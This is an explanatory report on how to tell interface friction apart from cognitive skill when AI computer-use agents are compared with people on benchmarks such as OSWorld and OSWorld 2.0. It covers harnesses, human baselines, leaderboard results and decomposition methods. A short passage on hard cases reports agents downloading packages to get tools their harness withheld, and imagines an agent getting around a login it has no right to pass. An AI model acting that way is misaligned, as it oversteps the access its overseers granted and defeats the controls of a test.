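# Separating interface friction from cognitive skill when AI agents are compared with people

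## What counts as interface friction, and what counts as skill?

Computer-use agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in ordinary software, such as editing a document, changing a setting or filling in a web form. Researchers test them on fixed sets of tasks, called benchmarks, and compare the share of tasks that agents complete with the share that people complete. Agents now score higher than people on several benchmarks. These results are hard to interpret because people and agents often operate the software in quite different ways, and the way it is operated can by itself raise or lower a score.

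A spreadsheet task from OSWorld, a widely used benchmark of desktop tasks, shows why interface friction is hard to separate from skill. The solver has to fill every blank cell in the range B1:E30 with the value from the cell above. A person would probably use the mouse to copy and paste values into each gap, which is tedious but not difficult. An agent can instead write a short Python script that opens the file, fills the blanks, and saves. It does have to find out which file to edit, since the task starts with the spreadsheet already open on the screen. Epoch AI, a research group that went through the benchmark task by task, notes that no person would do the job this way and that a model loses no marks for doing so.

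The agent loses no marks for using a script, because the verifier, the program that grades the attempt, checks only whether the machine has ended up in the required state. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate checking script for each task, which may read a saved file, a browser cookie or an application's settings. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* applies the same rule to an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. So the person and the agent both pass, and the benchmark records identical results. If the person overlooks a single blank cell, they fail and the agent passes. That difference would reflect the difficulty of repetitive work with a mouse, and would be very weak evidence about who understands spreadsheets better.

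### The agent and its ways into the software

A language model on its own takes in text or images and produces text, so it cannot open a file. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary for developers, explains that the model can output a request to use a tool, but other software has to carry it out. That software, the harness, also supplies the model with observations, tools and memory, and limits how many steps it may take. An agent is the model and the harness together. The glossary notes that some developers say "scaffold" for all or part of the harness, but here "harness" covers everything around the model.

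*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 114 long tasks that mix screen work with typed commands. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 41.2% of them in one harness, Claude Code, and 13.2% in another, Codex CLI, although both had the same added screen controls. A comparison between Claude's score and people's scores is therefore incomplete without the name of the harness.

The interface is everything a person or an agent uses to observe and change a piece of software. For most people that means a graphical user interface, or GUI, with a screen, a mouse and a keyboard. An agent may observe the same program in several ways. A screenshot is a picture in which the model must find the buttons. An accessibility tree is a text description of the elements on the screen, originally made for the screen readers that blind people use. On a web page, the agent can also read the underlying code.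 Anthropic finds that extracting text from the code is more efficient for summarising a Wikipedia article, while taking screenshots is more efficient for finding a laptop case on Amazon, because the code of a shopping page is enormous.

Ways of acting differ just as much. In OSWorld, the agent controls the mouse by writing Python, such as a command to click at the point 300 pixels across and 540 down. Even this only loosely resembles using a human hand, because Xie and colleagues allow such commands inside a loop, so two lines of code can press the same key thirty times.

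A programmatic interface is a way to use software through code or typed commands, without a pointer. The command line is the oldest kind. Another is the API (application programming interface), a set of functions that one program offers to others. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of scheduling a one-hour meeting in Google Calendar. An agent with the API makes a single call, while an agent with only the screen has to open the page, find the date, fill in the fields and click to save, and it can go wrong at any of these steps.

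More recently, developers have begun to offer language models functions called MCP tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) adds such tools to the OSWorld tasks. One task required the agent to copy a column headed "Revenue" into a new sheet. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded when it had tools for creating a sheet and copying data, but without them it failed to select the column. The model presumably understood what a column was in both cases, so the failure probably came from the interface.

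An API can also limit an agent more than a GUI does. Zhang and colleagues point out that an API agent can call only the functions developers chose to expose, whereas a GUI agent can in principle operate anything visible on the screen.

Both routes depend on access, meaning the accounts, permissions, credentials and legal standing that a system requires of its users. The single calendar call, for example, works only with valid authentication. Access is separate from interface friction and skill because neither a better-designed calendar nor greater skill would help a solver who has no account.

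### A working definition

Interface friction is performance lost because of the interface. To measure it, an experimenter changes the interface and keeps the task, the solver and the verifier the same. Cognitive skill is what the solver contributes by understanding the task, planning, keeping track of information and checking the result, whichever interface it uses. Performance that remains after the interface changes is evidence of skill.

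Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, ran nearly the experiment that this definition calls for. They gave the same agent the same tasks with the same verifiers and changed only the release of the desktop program it worked on. With an old release of QGIS, a program for making maps, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 33% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. With the newest release it solved 65%. The model's knowledge of geography was the same both times, so those 32 points are the friction of the old release relative to the new one. Nobody has a frictionless version of QGIS to use as a zero, so friction is always a difference between two interfaces that someone has tried.

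Other comparisons are slightly less clean. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 440 desktop tasks so that agents restricted to the screen and agents restricted to commands had identical goals, starting states and verifiers. GPT-5.4 passed 59.1% through the screen and 24.3% through commands. Much of the shortfall arose because the available commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the verifiers' checkpoints, so on many tasks the agent had no way to make the required change. But the command-line agent also ran in a different harness, Codex, so the 35-point gap reflects a change of solver as well as a change of interface.

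The idea behind the definition is older than computer-use agents. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a creature knows or can do in principle, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons of people with machines have neglected this distinction, and draws examples from studies of infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. This suggests that they expect it to fall and that poor control of their hands hides this knowledge. A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may fail to learn speech only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never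 acquired the grammar.

A test's answer format can cause interface friction for language models. A model that cannot answer in the required format may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

A measured skill is only ever a provisional estimate, because an agent that scores low through one interface, or through three, might have done better through a fourth. Animal researchers have worried about the same problem for sixty years. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) reviews the case of pigeons, which for a long time seemed unable to learn the general rule "choose the one that matches". Then experimenters made the birds peck the sample twenty times before the choices appeared, and trained them on three patterns instead of two. The pigeons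 then did as well as monkeys on new patterns. M. E. Bitterman, who in 1965 gave the name "contextual variable" to such non-cognitive influences, also asked whether one could ever rule them all out.

The monkeys needed only one response to the sample and two patterns, and Colombo and Scarf consider the amount of accommodation a species requires to be the main difference in intelligence between species. If they are right, the definition cannot draw a perfectly sharp line between friction and skill. An agent that works well through one carefully prepared interface and badly through all others lacks something that a more adaptable agent has, even if their best scores are equal.

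### Friction on either side

Interface friction can lower the performance of both people and agents. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 60 everyday Windows tasks. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78.3% of them under its usual conditions, 41.7% when it had to use the keyboard alone, and 28.3% when the screen was magnified to 150%, so that less of it was visible at once. Eight sighted people succeeded on 99% of tasks and took 92 seconds on average, while eight blind and low-vision people, working by keyboard and screen reader, succeeded on 85% and took 211 seconds. The human comparison is looser because it is between different people, whereas the same agent was tested under each condition. In one task, though, the gap between the two groups almost certainly came from friction rather than reasoning. Participants had to record a chosen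 area of the screen, and all eight sighted people did so by dragging the mouse across it. None of the blind and low-vision participants completed the task, because the keyboard route needed complex shortcuts that they had never used.

A raw comparison can therefore understate or overstate the agent's skill relative to the person's. An agent that understands the spreadsheet task but clicks a few pixels wide of the cell scores below its skill. If a person understands the task equally well but loses their place in the third column, they also score below their skill, and the agent looks better than it should. If both happen, the errors may or may not cancel, and readers can't tell which from the two totals alone.

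Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a flawed comparison of people and language models on a test of grammar. People had outperformed the models on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Millière and Rathkopf call this mistake "auxiliary oversight", which means assuming that failure on a test always shows a lack of the ability being tested. They write about models, but it is also a mistake to assume that a person who fails because of a bad menu lacks the ability.

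### Hard cases

Reading a screen is one part of computer work that is hard to classify as either friction or skill. If an agent knows which command it wants and can't find it in a screenshot, but finds it immediately in the accessibility tree, the problem is friction by the definition. The blind participants' 85% supports this view, since most of them did the tasks with no picture. Yet finding things on a screen also takes knowledge. One of the sighted participants in the same study knew that PowerPoint could change a slide's orientation, but looked under "Layout" and failed the task because the control is under "Design", then "Slide Size", then "Custom Slide Size". Either a better menu or more experience with PowerPoint would have prevented the failure.

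The decision to write a script is even harder to classify. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 hired workers with four agent systems on 16 work tasks. The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including design, even when they had screen controls and training in how to use them. The people could use any software they liked, and mostly worked through visual interfaces. An office worker who realised that the blank cells called for ten lines of Python would get credit for good judgement, and it seems unfair to deny an agent the same credit. Millière and Rathkopf would give it, because they judge a method by whether it is general, not by whether people use it, and the fill-down script would work as well on 30,000 rows as on 30.

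But a script works only if the machine lets the solver run code, which is a property of the interface. Epoch AI counts about 15% of OSWorld tasks as needing only a terminal, and in another 30% scripts can replace much of the intended screen work, so whether scripting counts as skill or as part of the interface matters for a large share of the benchmark. Epoch AI also saw models download packages for editing spreadsheets when their harness included no tool for running code. An agent that does this changes its own interface during the test, so the experimenter has not held the interface fixed as intended.

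An employee is usually signed in already and hardly notices a login page, but an agent may have no account, or no phone on which to receive a code. Most evaluations on OSWorld leave out eight tasks that involve Google Drive because of technical trouble with Google accounts, so their scores don't measure the effect of this obstacle. An API key would remove it, but a key is also a permission that somebody has to grant, so the obstacle is not purely a matter of interface. Zhang and colleagues observe that developers can secure each function of an API separately, while an agent at the screen may stumble into privileged or destructive operations that the interface happens to show. Switching between the API and the screen therefore often changes what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that finds its own way around a login it has no right to pass has shown ability, but an employer might want a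 benchmark to mark that as a failure.

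## What have agents and people scored, and under what conditions?

Developers of computer-use agents usually compare them with one human score, the 72.36% that Xie and colleagues measured on OSWorld in 2024. The best agent in that study scored 12.24%. The leading agent has since reached 90.2%, while the human score used for comparison hasn't changed. How much this reversal means depends on who the people were and whether they and the agents took the same test.

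### The human score on OSWorld

OSWorld has 369 tasks on a desktop computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Of these, 268 need one application, such as the Chrome browser, a LibreOffice office program or the image editor GIMP, and 101 need several. Xie and colleagues found most of the tasks in tutorials, help forums and similar places, and took 84 from older benchmarks. Thirty tasks are impossible, for example because they ask for a feature that doesn't exist, and a solver passes these by declaring them infeasible.

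The human testers were computer science students with basic software skills who had seen neither the tasks nor the software before. They took a median of 112 seconds per task, though a fair number of tasks took fifteen minutes or more. Their score of 72.36% corresponds to 267 of 369 tasks. The separate scores for five groups of software also correspond to whole numbers of tasks (18 of 24 for the operating system, 84 of 117 for office programs), so each task almost certainly had a single human verdict, pass or fail. Treating the tasks as a random sample gives a margin of error of about 4.6 points either way. This margin doesn't include differences between testers, which can't be measured from one verdict per task.

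The students passed 84.91% of the tasks that took under a minute and 81.08% of those that took one to three minutes, but only 49.57% of longer tasks. The longer tasks make up about 30% of the benchmark and account for more than half of the human failures. The link between length and failure may be partly circular, since a person who can't find the right menu takes longer and is also more likely to fail.

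Someone who edits images in GIMP every day would presumably have done better. The sighted people in Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues' Windows study failed almost none of their tasks, although those tasks may have been easier. So 72.36% is best read as the score of capable newcomers. Xie and colleagues often noticed careless slips in repetitive work such as copying and pasting. Other failures would come from unfamiliar menus, and the total doesn't separate the two kinds.

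### Agent scores from 2024 to 2026

GPT-4 scored the 12.24% by reading the accessibility tree, with a limit of 15 steps. The best agent that saw only screenshots, built on Gemini Pro Vision, scored 5.80%. *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, the company Yutori's copy of the official results up to 7 August 2026, shows which agents had the accessibility tree, which could issue code alongside mouse and keyboard actions, and which made several attempts at a task. No agent that scored above 50% used the tree. The entries below show how the other two conditions affected scores.

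| Date on the board | Agent | Score | Separate code actions | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Agent S2.5 with o3 | 56.0% | No | 1 |
| August 2025 | CoAct-1 | 60.8% | Yes | 1 |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% | Yes | 10 |
| February 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | Yes | 1 |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | No | 1 |
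| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | No | 1 |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Yes | 1 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | No | 1 |

The date when agents passed the human score varies by about four months, depending on whether they can use separate code actions and how many attempts they get. An agent with code and ten attempts per task passed it in December 2025, one with code and a single attempt in February 2026, and one without separate code actions in April. The extra attempts mattered a good deal, since a version of Agent S3 using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 66.0% with one attempt.

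The step limit can matter even more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The 15-step score alone would underestimate the model by 20 points.

It is harder to tell how much code actions add. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% without them and 81.5% in another company's harness, Pointer, which allowed them. But the whole harness changed along with the code actions, so the nine-point gap can't all be attributed to them. An agent without separate code actions can also still use code, because it can type a script into a terminal window with only a mouse and keyboard.

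Developers also publish scores that they measured themselves, under their own settings. Steel.dev, a company that tracks such results, listed 86.1% as the highest self-reported score on 10 October 2026, about the same as the best official result without code actions. Anthropic averages five runs of up to 100 steps on 361 tasks. Xie and colleagues permit this smaller set, which omits the Google Drive tasks. Anthropic also replaced an earlier score of 79.6% for its model Claude Mythos Preview with a new one after revising the harness.

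None of these scores accounts for speed, so an agent that passes slowly gets the same mark as a student who passes quickly. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) reports that agents can take tens of minutes over a task that a human expert might finish in a couple of minutes.

### The repairs of July 2025

Every score in the table comes from a repaired version of OSWorld, but the human score comes from the version before the repairs. XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, released the repaired version on 28 July 2025. Its *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes more than 300 corrections, most of them to the checking scripts, because the maintainers wanted to leave the tasks unchanged where possible.

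Some of the faults would have lowered a competent person's score. One task was to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, but the instructions didn't make clear whether the empty line between them counted, so a solver could fail despite reading them reasonably. Other checking scripts rejected spreadsheet formulas that differed from the model answer but did the same job. A few tasks marked as impossible could be done by installing an extension or using a second program.

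The students would therefore probably have scored higher on the repaired test, but the number of corrections is a poor guide to how much higher. Many corrections dealt with websites that had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors, problems the students may never have met. Some scripts may also have passed work that was wrong.

The students failed 102 tasks. About 50 of those failures would have to be grading mistakes for their score to match Claude Fable 5's 86.0%, and about 66 for it to match the leaderboard's top score of 90.2%. That seems like a lot, given that Xie and colleagues were already correcting faulty tasks while they ran the human tests. But they had spent more than 400 hours checking before the first release, and users still found some 300 problems, so a large error is possible.

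The maintainers do not appear to have tested people again. XLANG Lab took its human figure of about 72% from the original study, and Xie and colleagues' official page still listed 72.36% in June 2026. *OSWorld-Human* contains a human solution to every task, but these solutions show the fewest steps a person would need, so they do not help estimate how often an ordinary user succeeds.

### OSWorld 2.0

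Agents now score above 80% on the original benchmark, so it no longer separates the strongest ones very well. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with 108 much longer tasks. In one, the solver has to claim travel expenses after a conference by reading the reimbursement rules, finding receipts in an email account, checking them against bank records, looking up an employee number in an old claim and filling in a form on an awkward web portal. In some tasks, new messages change the requirements while the solver is working. In others, the solver should notice that something is missing and ask the user, who is played by a language model.

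The grading also changed. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint reached, while the strict score counts a task only if the solver reached all of them. One agent worked on the expense claim for 493 steps and submitted it with five expense lines and three attachments. It earned 76% of the partial credit but nothing under strict scoring, because it made mistakes in the daily allowances and left some images out of the attachments, errors that might well have led a finance department to return the claim.

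In the authors' tests in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a strict score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%, at a cost of about $72 per task. It worked from screenshots and had up to 500 steps, each of which could contain several actions. With one action per step, it scored 18.5% strict and 49.3% partial. GPT-5.5 reached 13.0% strict and 49.5% partial. On the original OSWorld, leading agents of this generation scored around 80%.

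The results table has no human score to compare with the 20.6%. Two people worked through every task to make sure that it was possible, and the authors removed tasks that were infeasible or ambiguous. This shows that people can do the tasks, but not how often an office worker would complete one perfectly on the first try. Under strict scoring, a person who got each of a task's 27 checkpoints right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, would complete only about 44% of such tasks. Real mistakes aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but it would be wrong to assume that people score close to 100%.

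The benchmark instead gives estimated human times, with a median of about 1.6 hours. Two annotators each gave a range for every task, such as "10–30 min" or "2–5 hours". The task's time is the geometric mean of the two ranges' midpoints (the square root of their product), so midpoints of 20 and 90 minutes give about 42 minutes. Yuan and colleagues call the median 48 times longer than that of the original OSWorld. The tasks are clearly much longer, but the factor of 48 shouldn't be taken as exact, because the original times came from students who were new to the software and the new ones are broad estimates for a skilled user.

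The agents did worse on tasks with longer estimated times. GPT-5.5 completed 24.0% of the tasks under 45 minutes and none of the 17 longest, all estimated at 163 minutes or more. Even among tasks estimated at under half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the agents on average, and 44.4% were hard. One difficulty was an advertisement that a person would close without thinking. It kept moving around the screen, so its close button had moved by the time the agent clicked.

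Scores have risen quickly since June, but the conditions have multiplied too. Steel.dev collects the results with notes on how each was obtained, and its list from late November 2026 includes these:

| Agent | Tested by | Partial | Strict | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's authors | 54.8% | 20.6% | June release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% | 500 steps |
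| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% | 500 steps, several actions per step |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% | August release, Meta's harness |
| Simular Sai | Simular | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular's own agent system |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 72.6% | – | August release, offline tasks only |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% | August release, modified tasks and grading |

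Yuan and colleagues advise against comparing scores across releases, since each release can change the tasks and the grading. Claude Fable 5.1's strict score is double the best from June, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading, and it is unclear how much of the increase these changes explain. The evidence for progress up to Claude Opus 5 is stronger. Anthropic reported a partial score of 70.6% for that model, and Snorkel AI, a data company that helped create the benchmark, got 68.3% in its own run. The closeness of the two results suggests that Anthropic's settings did not inflate the score much.

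The ranking also depends on which score is used. Simular Sai is ahead of Claude Opus 5 on partial credit but behind it on completed tasks. Steel.dev ranks agents by partial credit, while Epoch AI charts completed tasks. Completed tasks seem more relevant to how much work an agent could take over unaided, because someone has to find and finish whatever the agent left undone.

### Two benchmarks in the browser

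WebArena tests agents on 812 tasks in working copies of websites, including an online shop and a discussion forum. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), who built it, had five computer science graduate students try 170 of the tasks. The students succeeded on 78.24%. Xie and colleagues later gave a sample of 100 tasks to their own students, who succeeded on 88% and took a median of 35 seconds. Luck in the choice of tasks could explain some of the ten-point difference, and the two groups may also have differed in care or experience. An agent that scored 83% would therefore beat the students in the first study but not those in the second. GPT-4 scored 14.41% when the benchmark came out. OpenAI's Operator reached 58.1% in January 2025, but that score is too old to show much about current agents.

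OpenAI's *BrowseComp* (2025) requires solvers to find short facts that are very hard to track down on the live web. It includes only questions that the models of the time had failed to answer. The human testers had written questions for the benchmark but were not given their own. They could not use AI assistants, and they could give up on a question after two hours. They gave up on 70.8% of 1,255 questions and answered 86.4% of the rest correctly, for an overall success rate of about 25%. OpenAI's research agent, Deep Research, scored 51.5% when the benchmark was published.

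BrowseComp requires almost no operation of an interface beyond searching and reading, so agents' scores on it don't show that they were better at using websites in 2025 than at using desktop software. The number of pages wore people out, while an agent can read pages far faster and doesn't lose patience. A human score on this benchmark largely measures how much a person can read in two hours.

### How good is the OSWorld baseline?

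Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, drew up a checklist for human baselines from the literature on measurement and used it to review 115 published ones. They want researchers to define the population their testers represent, recruit enough testers, and give people and models the same items under comparable conditions, with comparable effort. They also want researchers to report the uncertainty in the human score and describe the testing in enough detail for others to repeat it.

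The OSWorld baseline has strengths by these standards. The students attempted every task, whereas WebArena's testers attempted about a fifth of theirs, and Xie and colleagues recorded times as well as results. But the paper's section on human performance doesn't give the number of students, their pay or any time limit. It also doesn't make clear whether they could solve tasks by writing scripts, which matters a great deal because the agents could. The score is reported without a margin of error, and since July 2025 the human and agent scores have not been based on the same items.

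The choice of testers is a more basic problem because it limits what the comparison can show. Computer science students who have never opened the program are a reasonable stand-in for a bright new employee on the first morning, but a poor one for someone who has done the job for five years. An employer deciding whether to hand the work to an agent would compare the agent with the experienced worker.

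Even so, Claude Fable 5's lead of almost 14 points is well beyond the sampling error in both scores. Unless about half of the students' failures were grading mistakes, the best agents beat newcomers like these students on short desktop tasks when speed doesn't count. OSWorld doesn't compare agents with experienced users, and OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks, doesn't yet have a human success rate.

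## How can a performance gap be split into an interface part and a skill part?

Splitting a gap between people and an agent takes four scores: each side's score with the GUI, and each side's score with a programmatic interface. Most headline comparisons use only two, often the score of an agent that can call an API or run scripts and the score of people using a mouse and keyboard. Both the solver and the interface then differ, so the two scores can't show how much each contributes to the gap.

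The scores below are invented. "API" stands for any programmatic interface, and the tasks, verifiers and access are the same in all four cells.

| | With the GUI | With the API |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 60% |
| Agent | 70% | 85% |

The headline result would be a 13-point lead for the agent, 85% against 72%, which compares opposite corners of the table. Real comparisons are less clear-cut, since an OSWorld agent that types scripts into a terminal window falls between the two columns.

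### Two ways to get from 72 to 85

Suppose people score 72 using a GUI and an agent scores 70 using the same GUI. Giving the agent an API raises its score to 85. Skill then contributes −2 points to the 13-point gap, and the interface contributes 15.

Suppose instead that the people switch to the API before the agent replaces them. Their score falls from 72 to 60, perhaps because most of them have never typed a command. Replacing them with the agent then raises the score to 85. In this order, skill contributes 25 points and the interface −12. Both splits are correct, and both add up to the 13-point gap.

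They disagree because the API helps the agent and hurts the people. The size of the disagreement is the interaction term, the difference between what the API does for the agent and what it does for the people:

Interaction = (85 − 70) − (60 − 72) = 27 points

If the API changed both scores by the same amount, the interaction would be zero and both orders would give the same answer. Otherwise a common solution is to average the two orders:

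Skill part = ½ × [(70 − 72) + (85 − 60)] = 11.5 points

Interface part = ½ × [(85 − 70) + (60 − 72)] = 1.5 points

This average is the Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 method for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, Shorrocks (2013) used it to build a general method for studying inequality. According to *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025), the Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties: the parts add up to the whole, the order of the factors makes no difference, a factor that never affects the outcome gets zero, and the parts scale in proportion to the outcome.

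The rule gives half the interaction to each factor, so here 13.5 of the 27 points go to skill and 13.5 to the interface. This equal split is a reasonable convention, but it isn't based on anything about the tasks. When the interaction is this large, the four scores are more informative than the average.

### The likeness to wage gaps

Social scientists have split gaps in this way for decades. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace the method to the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa, who in 1955 separated differences between two groups' rates, such as death rates, from differences in the groups' make-up. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder independently developed a similar method for wages. The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition divides a pay gap between men and women into a part due to characteristics such as education and a part due to different pay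 for the same characteristics. The analyst must choose whether to value the difference in education at men's pay rates or women's, which is equivalent to choosing the order of the two steps above.

Kitagawa used the average of the two groups' rates. If the interface is the characteristic, with every person in the GUI category and every agent in the API category, her formula attributes 1.5 points to the interface and 11.5 to everything else. The Shapley value gives the same split.

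Wage data usually include men and women at each level of education, so the analyst can estimate all the rates. A headline comparison of people and agents has no people in the API category, so that rate is missing. The unexplained part of a wage gap includes the effect of every difference the analyst failed to record, although economists have often read it as discrimination. The "skill" part of an agent's lead would likewise include the effect of a longer time limit or better motivation, unless the experimenter held these equal.

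### The score that is usually missing

Suppose the people in the table were programmers, who also scored 72% with the GUI but scored 90% with the API. The agent's headline lead is still 13 points, but the skill part is now −3.5 points and the interface part is 16.5. The agent is ahead only because the programmers had to use the GUI.

Each extra point that people score with the API moves half a point of the gap from the skill part to the interface part. The skill part reaches zero when people score 83%. If their score is unknown, an analyst can only say that the skill part is between −8.5 points (if people would score 100%) and 41.5 points (if they would score 0%).

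The 72% and the 90% have to come from the same programmers. If the 72% came from office workers, the people would have changed along with the interface. The two parts are also better reported in points than as shares of the gap. The interface part would be 127% of the programmers' gap, and Audoly and colleagues caution that proportions can mislead when some contributions are negative.

A researcher without the missing score could assume there is no interaction. People would then gain the same 15 points from the API as the agent and score 87%. That might be about right for programmers, but it is implausible for people who have never used a command line.

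### Changing the harness

Studies that run several models in several harnesses provide the best evidence on the size of interactions. They don't include people, and changing the harness changes more than the interface, but the statistical problem is the same.

*Agent psychometrics* (2026) treats an agent's ability as the sum of a model part and a harness part, with no interaction. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) tested that assumption on 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. Of the 111 models, 93 appeared in only one harness. For those, the results can't separate the model's effect from the harness's, and the split depends mostly on the statistical model's starting assumptions. In a smaller group of 35 runs that crossed models with harnesses, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the harness for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. The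 uncertainty range for the model's share was wide, from 54% to 93%.

So the interaction was small overall, but it could matter a lot for a particular model and harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in one company's harness, where GPT-4o scored only 26%. GPT-4o reached 38% to 39% in two other harnesses. Bulut's 5% includes chance variation between runs as well as the interaction. *MedicalHarness* (2026) separates the two by repeating each combination, and an experimenter would have to do the same for the four scores in the table.

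Researchers disagree about whether the model or the harness matters more. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks and estimated that the models' effects spanned 45 points and the harnesses' about 9. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point to the opposite pattern on SWE-bench Pro. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a common harness, while moving Claude Opus 4.5 to a different harness added 9.5 points. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, changing the harness shifted scores by 11 points and changing the model shifted them by 5 to 6.

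Much of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of models. Shi and colleagues included small, cheap models as well as leading ones, which makes the model appear to explain more of the variation. The other two comparisons used models of more similar strength. Each share of variation describes only the models and harnesses studied. There is no reason to expect it to carry over to a comparison of agents with people, because an agent and a person differ far more than two language models do.

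An experimenter can also use ablation, removing one part of a harness at a time to see what it contributes to a particular model when the other parts stay in place. Removing a part can raise or lower the model's performance. In one case that Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite, cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

### Replacing a part with a perfect one

An oracle test replaces one component of an agent with a perfect version and measures how much the score rises. Suppose an agent decides to click "Save" but can't reliably find the button. In the test, the agent names the button and the experimenter supplies its exact position. Any improvement in the score is what the agent was losing through poor grounding, which is the step of finding the place on the screen that matches an intended action. Zhou and colleagues note that in earlier studies, supplying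 the correct positions closed much of the gap in agents' performance.

The gains from separate oracle tests don't sum to the gain from fixing both kinds of error together. For example, a task might need both a correct plan, which an agent makes 75% of the time, and correct grounding, which it manages 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the agent succeeds on 60% of tasks. Perfect grounding would add 15 percentage points and perfect planning 20, but both together would add 40. The remaining 5 points come from tasks on which the agent would have made both mistakes, so it would still fail if only one were fixed.

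An oracle can also give the agent too much help. If the experimenter highlights the correct button before the agent has chosen one, the highlight reveals part of the plan as well as the button's position. Zhou and colleagues had a similar problem when they used the verifier's requirements to repair missing commands, and they treat the resulting score as an upper bound.

The same test would work with people. An expert could sit at the keyboard and carry out the participant's requests without suggesting any. A participant who knew that the slide needed a different orientation would pass even if they didn't know which menu to open.

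### Labelling the errors

An easier method is to read the records of failed attempts and label the cause of each failure. Li and Waldo (2024), in *WebSuite*, designed a set of web tasks for this purpose. They divided web use into operational actions such as clicking, navigational actions such as opening a menu, and informational actions such as filtering a list. Their software logged every action, so they could see where an attempt went wrong.

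One of their agents, SeeAct, clicked links well when that was the whole task. In a longer shopping task, it failed to click the right search result in all 13 attempts because it chose the box around the link instead of the link. A test of clicking alone would have missed this problem. Another agent, natbot, was asked for orders from the USA and filtered the customers' names for "USA" instead of their countries. This error falls under information in Li and Waldo's categories, but it is hard to say whether a clearer filter or a better model would have been the right remedy.

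People who label failures don't always agree. Shi and colleagues had two experienced annotators label 200 attempts with 12 types of failure. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled about 6,000 attempts, but its agreement with the human labels was only 0.51, and six of the types were too unreliable to report separately. Failures can also come from a broken task rather than from the interface or the agent. Reviewers in the same project rejected about a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken.

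Even a perfectly reliable error label doesn't show what would have happened without the error. An agent that fails because it misses a button at step 5 might otherwise have misread the instructions at step 20. Agents may also make the same slip and recover in successful attempts, which a study of failures alone won't count. Labels are a good way to choose which oracle test or ablation to run next, but they can't replace those tests.

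### Percentage points and log-odds

All the splits so far use percentage points, which are hard to interpret near 0% and 100%. An agent at 95% can gain at most 5 points from a better interface. This ceiling effect can create an interaction by itself.

Suppose an interface multiplies every solver's odds of success by four. A solver with a 50% success rate has odds of 1 to 1, which become 4 to 1, or 80%. A solver at 80% has odds of 4 to 1, which become 16 to 1, or about 94%. The weaker solver gains 30 percentage points and the stronger one about 14, so the interface seems to help the weaker solver more. In log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) where *p* is the success rate, both gain the same amount, so there is no interaction between interface and skill.

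The choice of scale changes the worked example only modestly. For the people who scored 60% with the API, skill accounts for 88% of the agent's lead when it is measured in percentage points and 78% when it is measured in log-odds. The choice would matter more if the scores were in the nineties.

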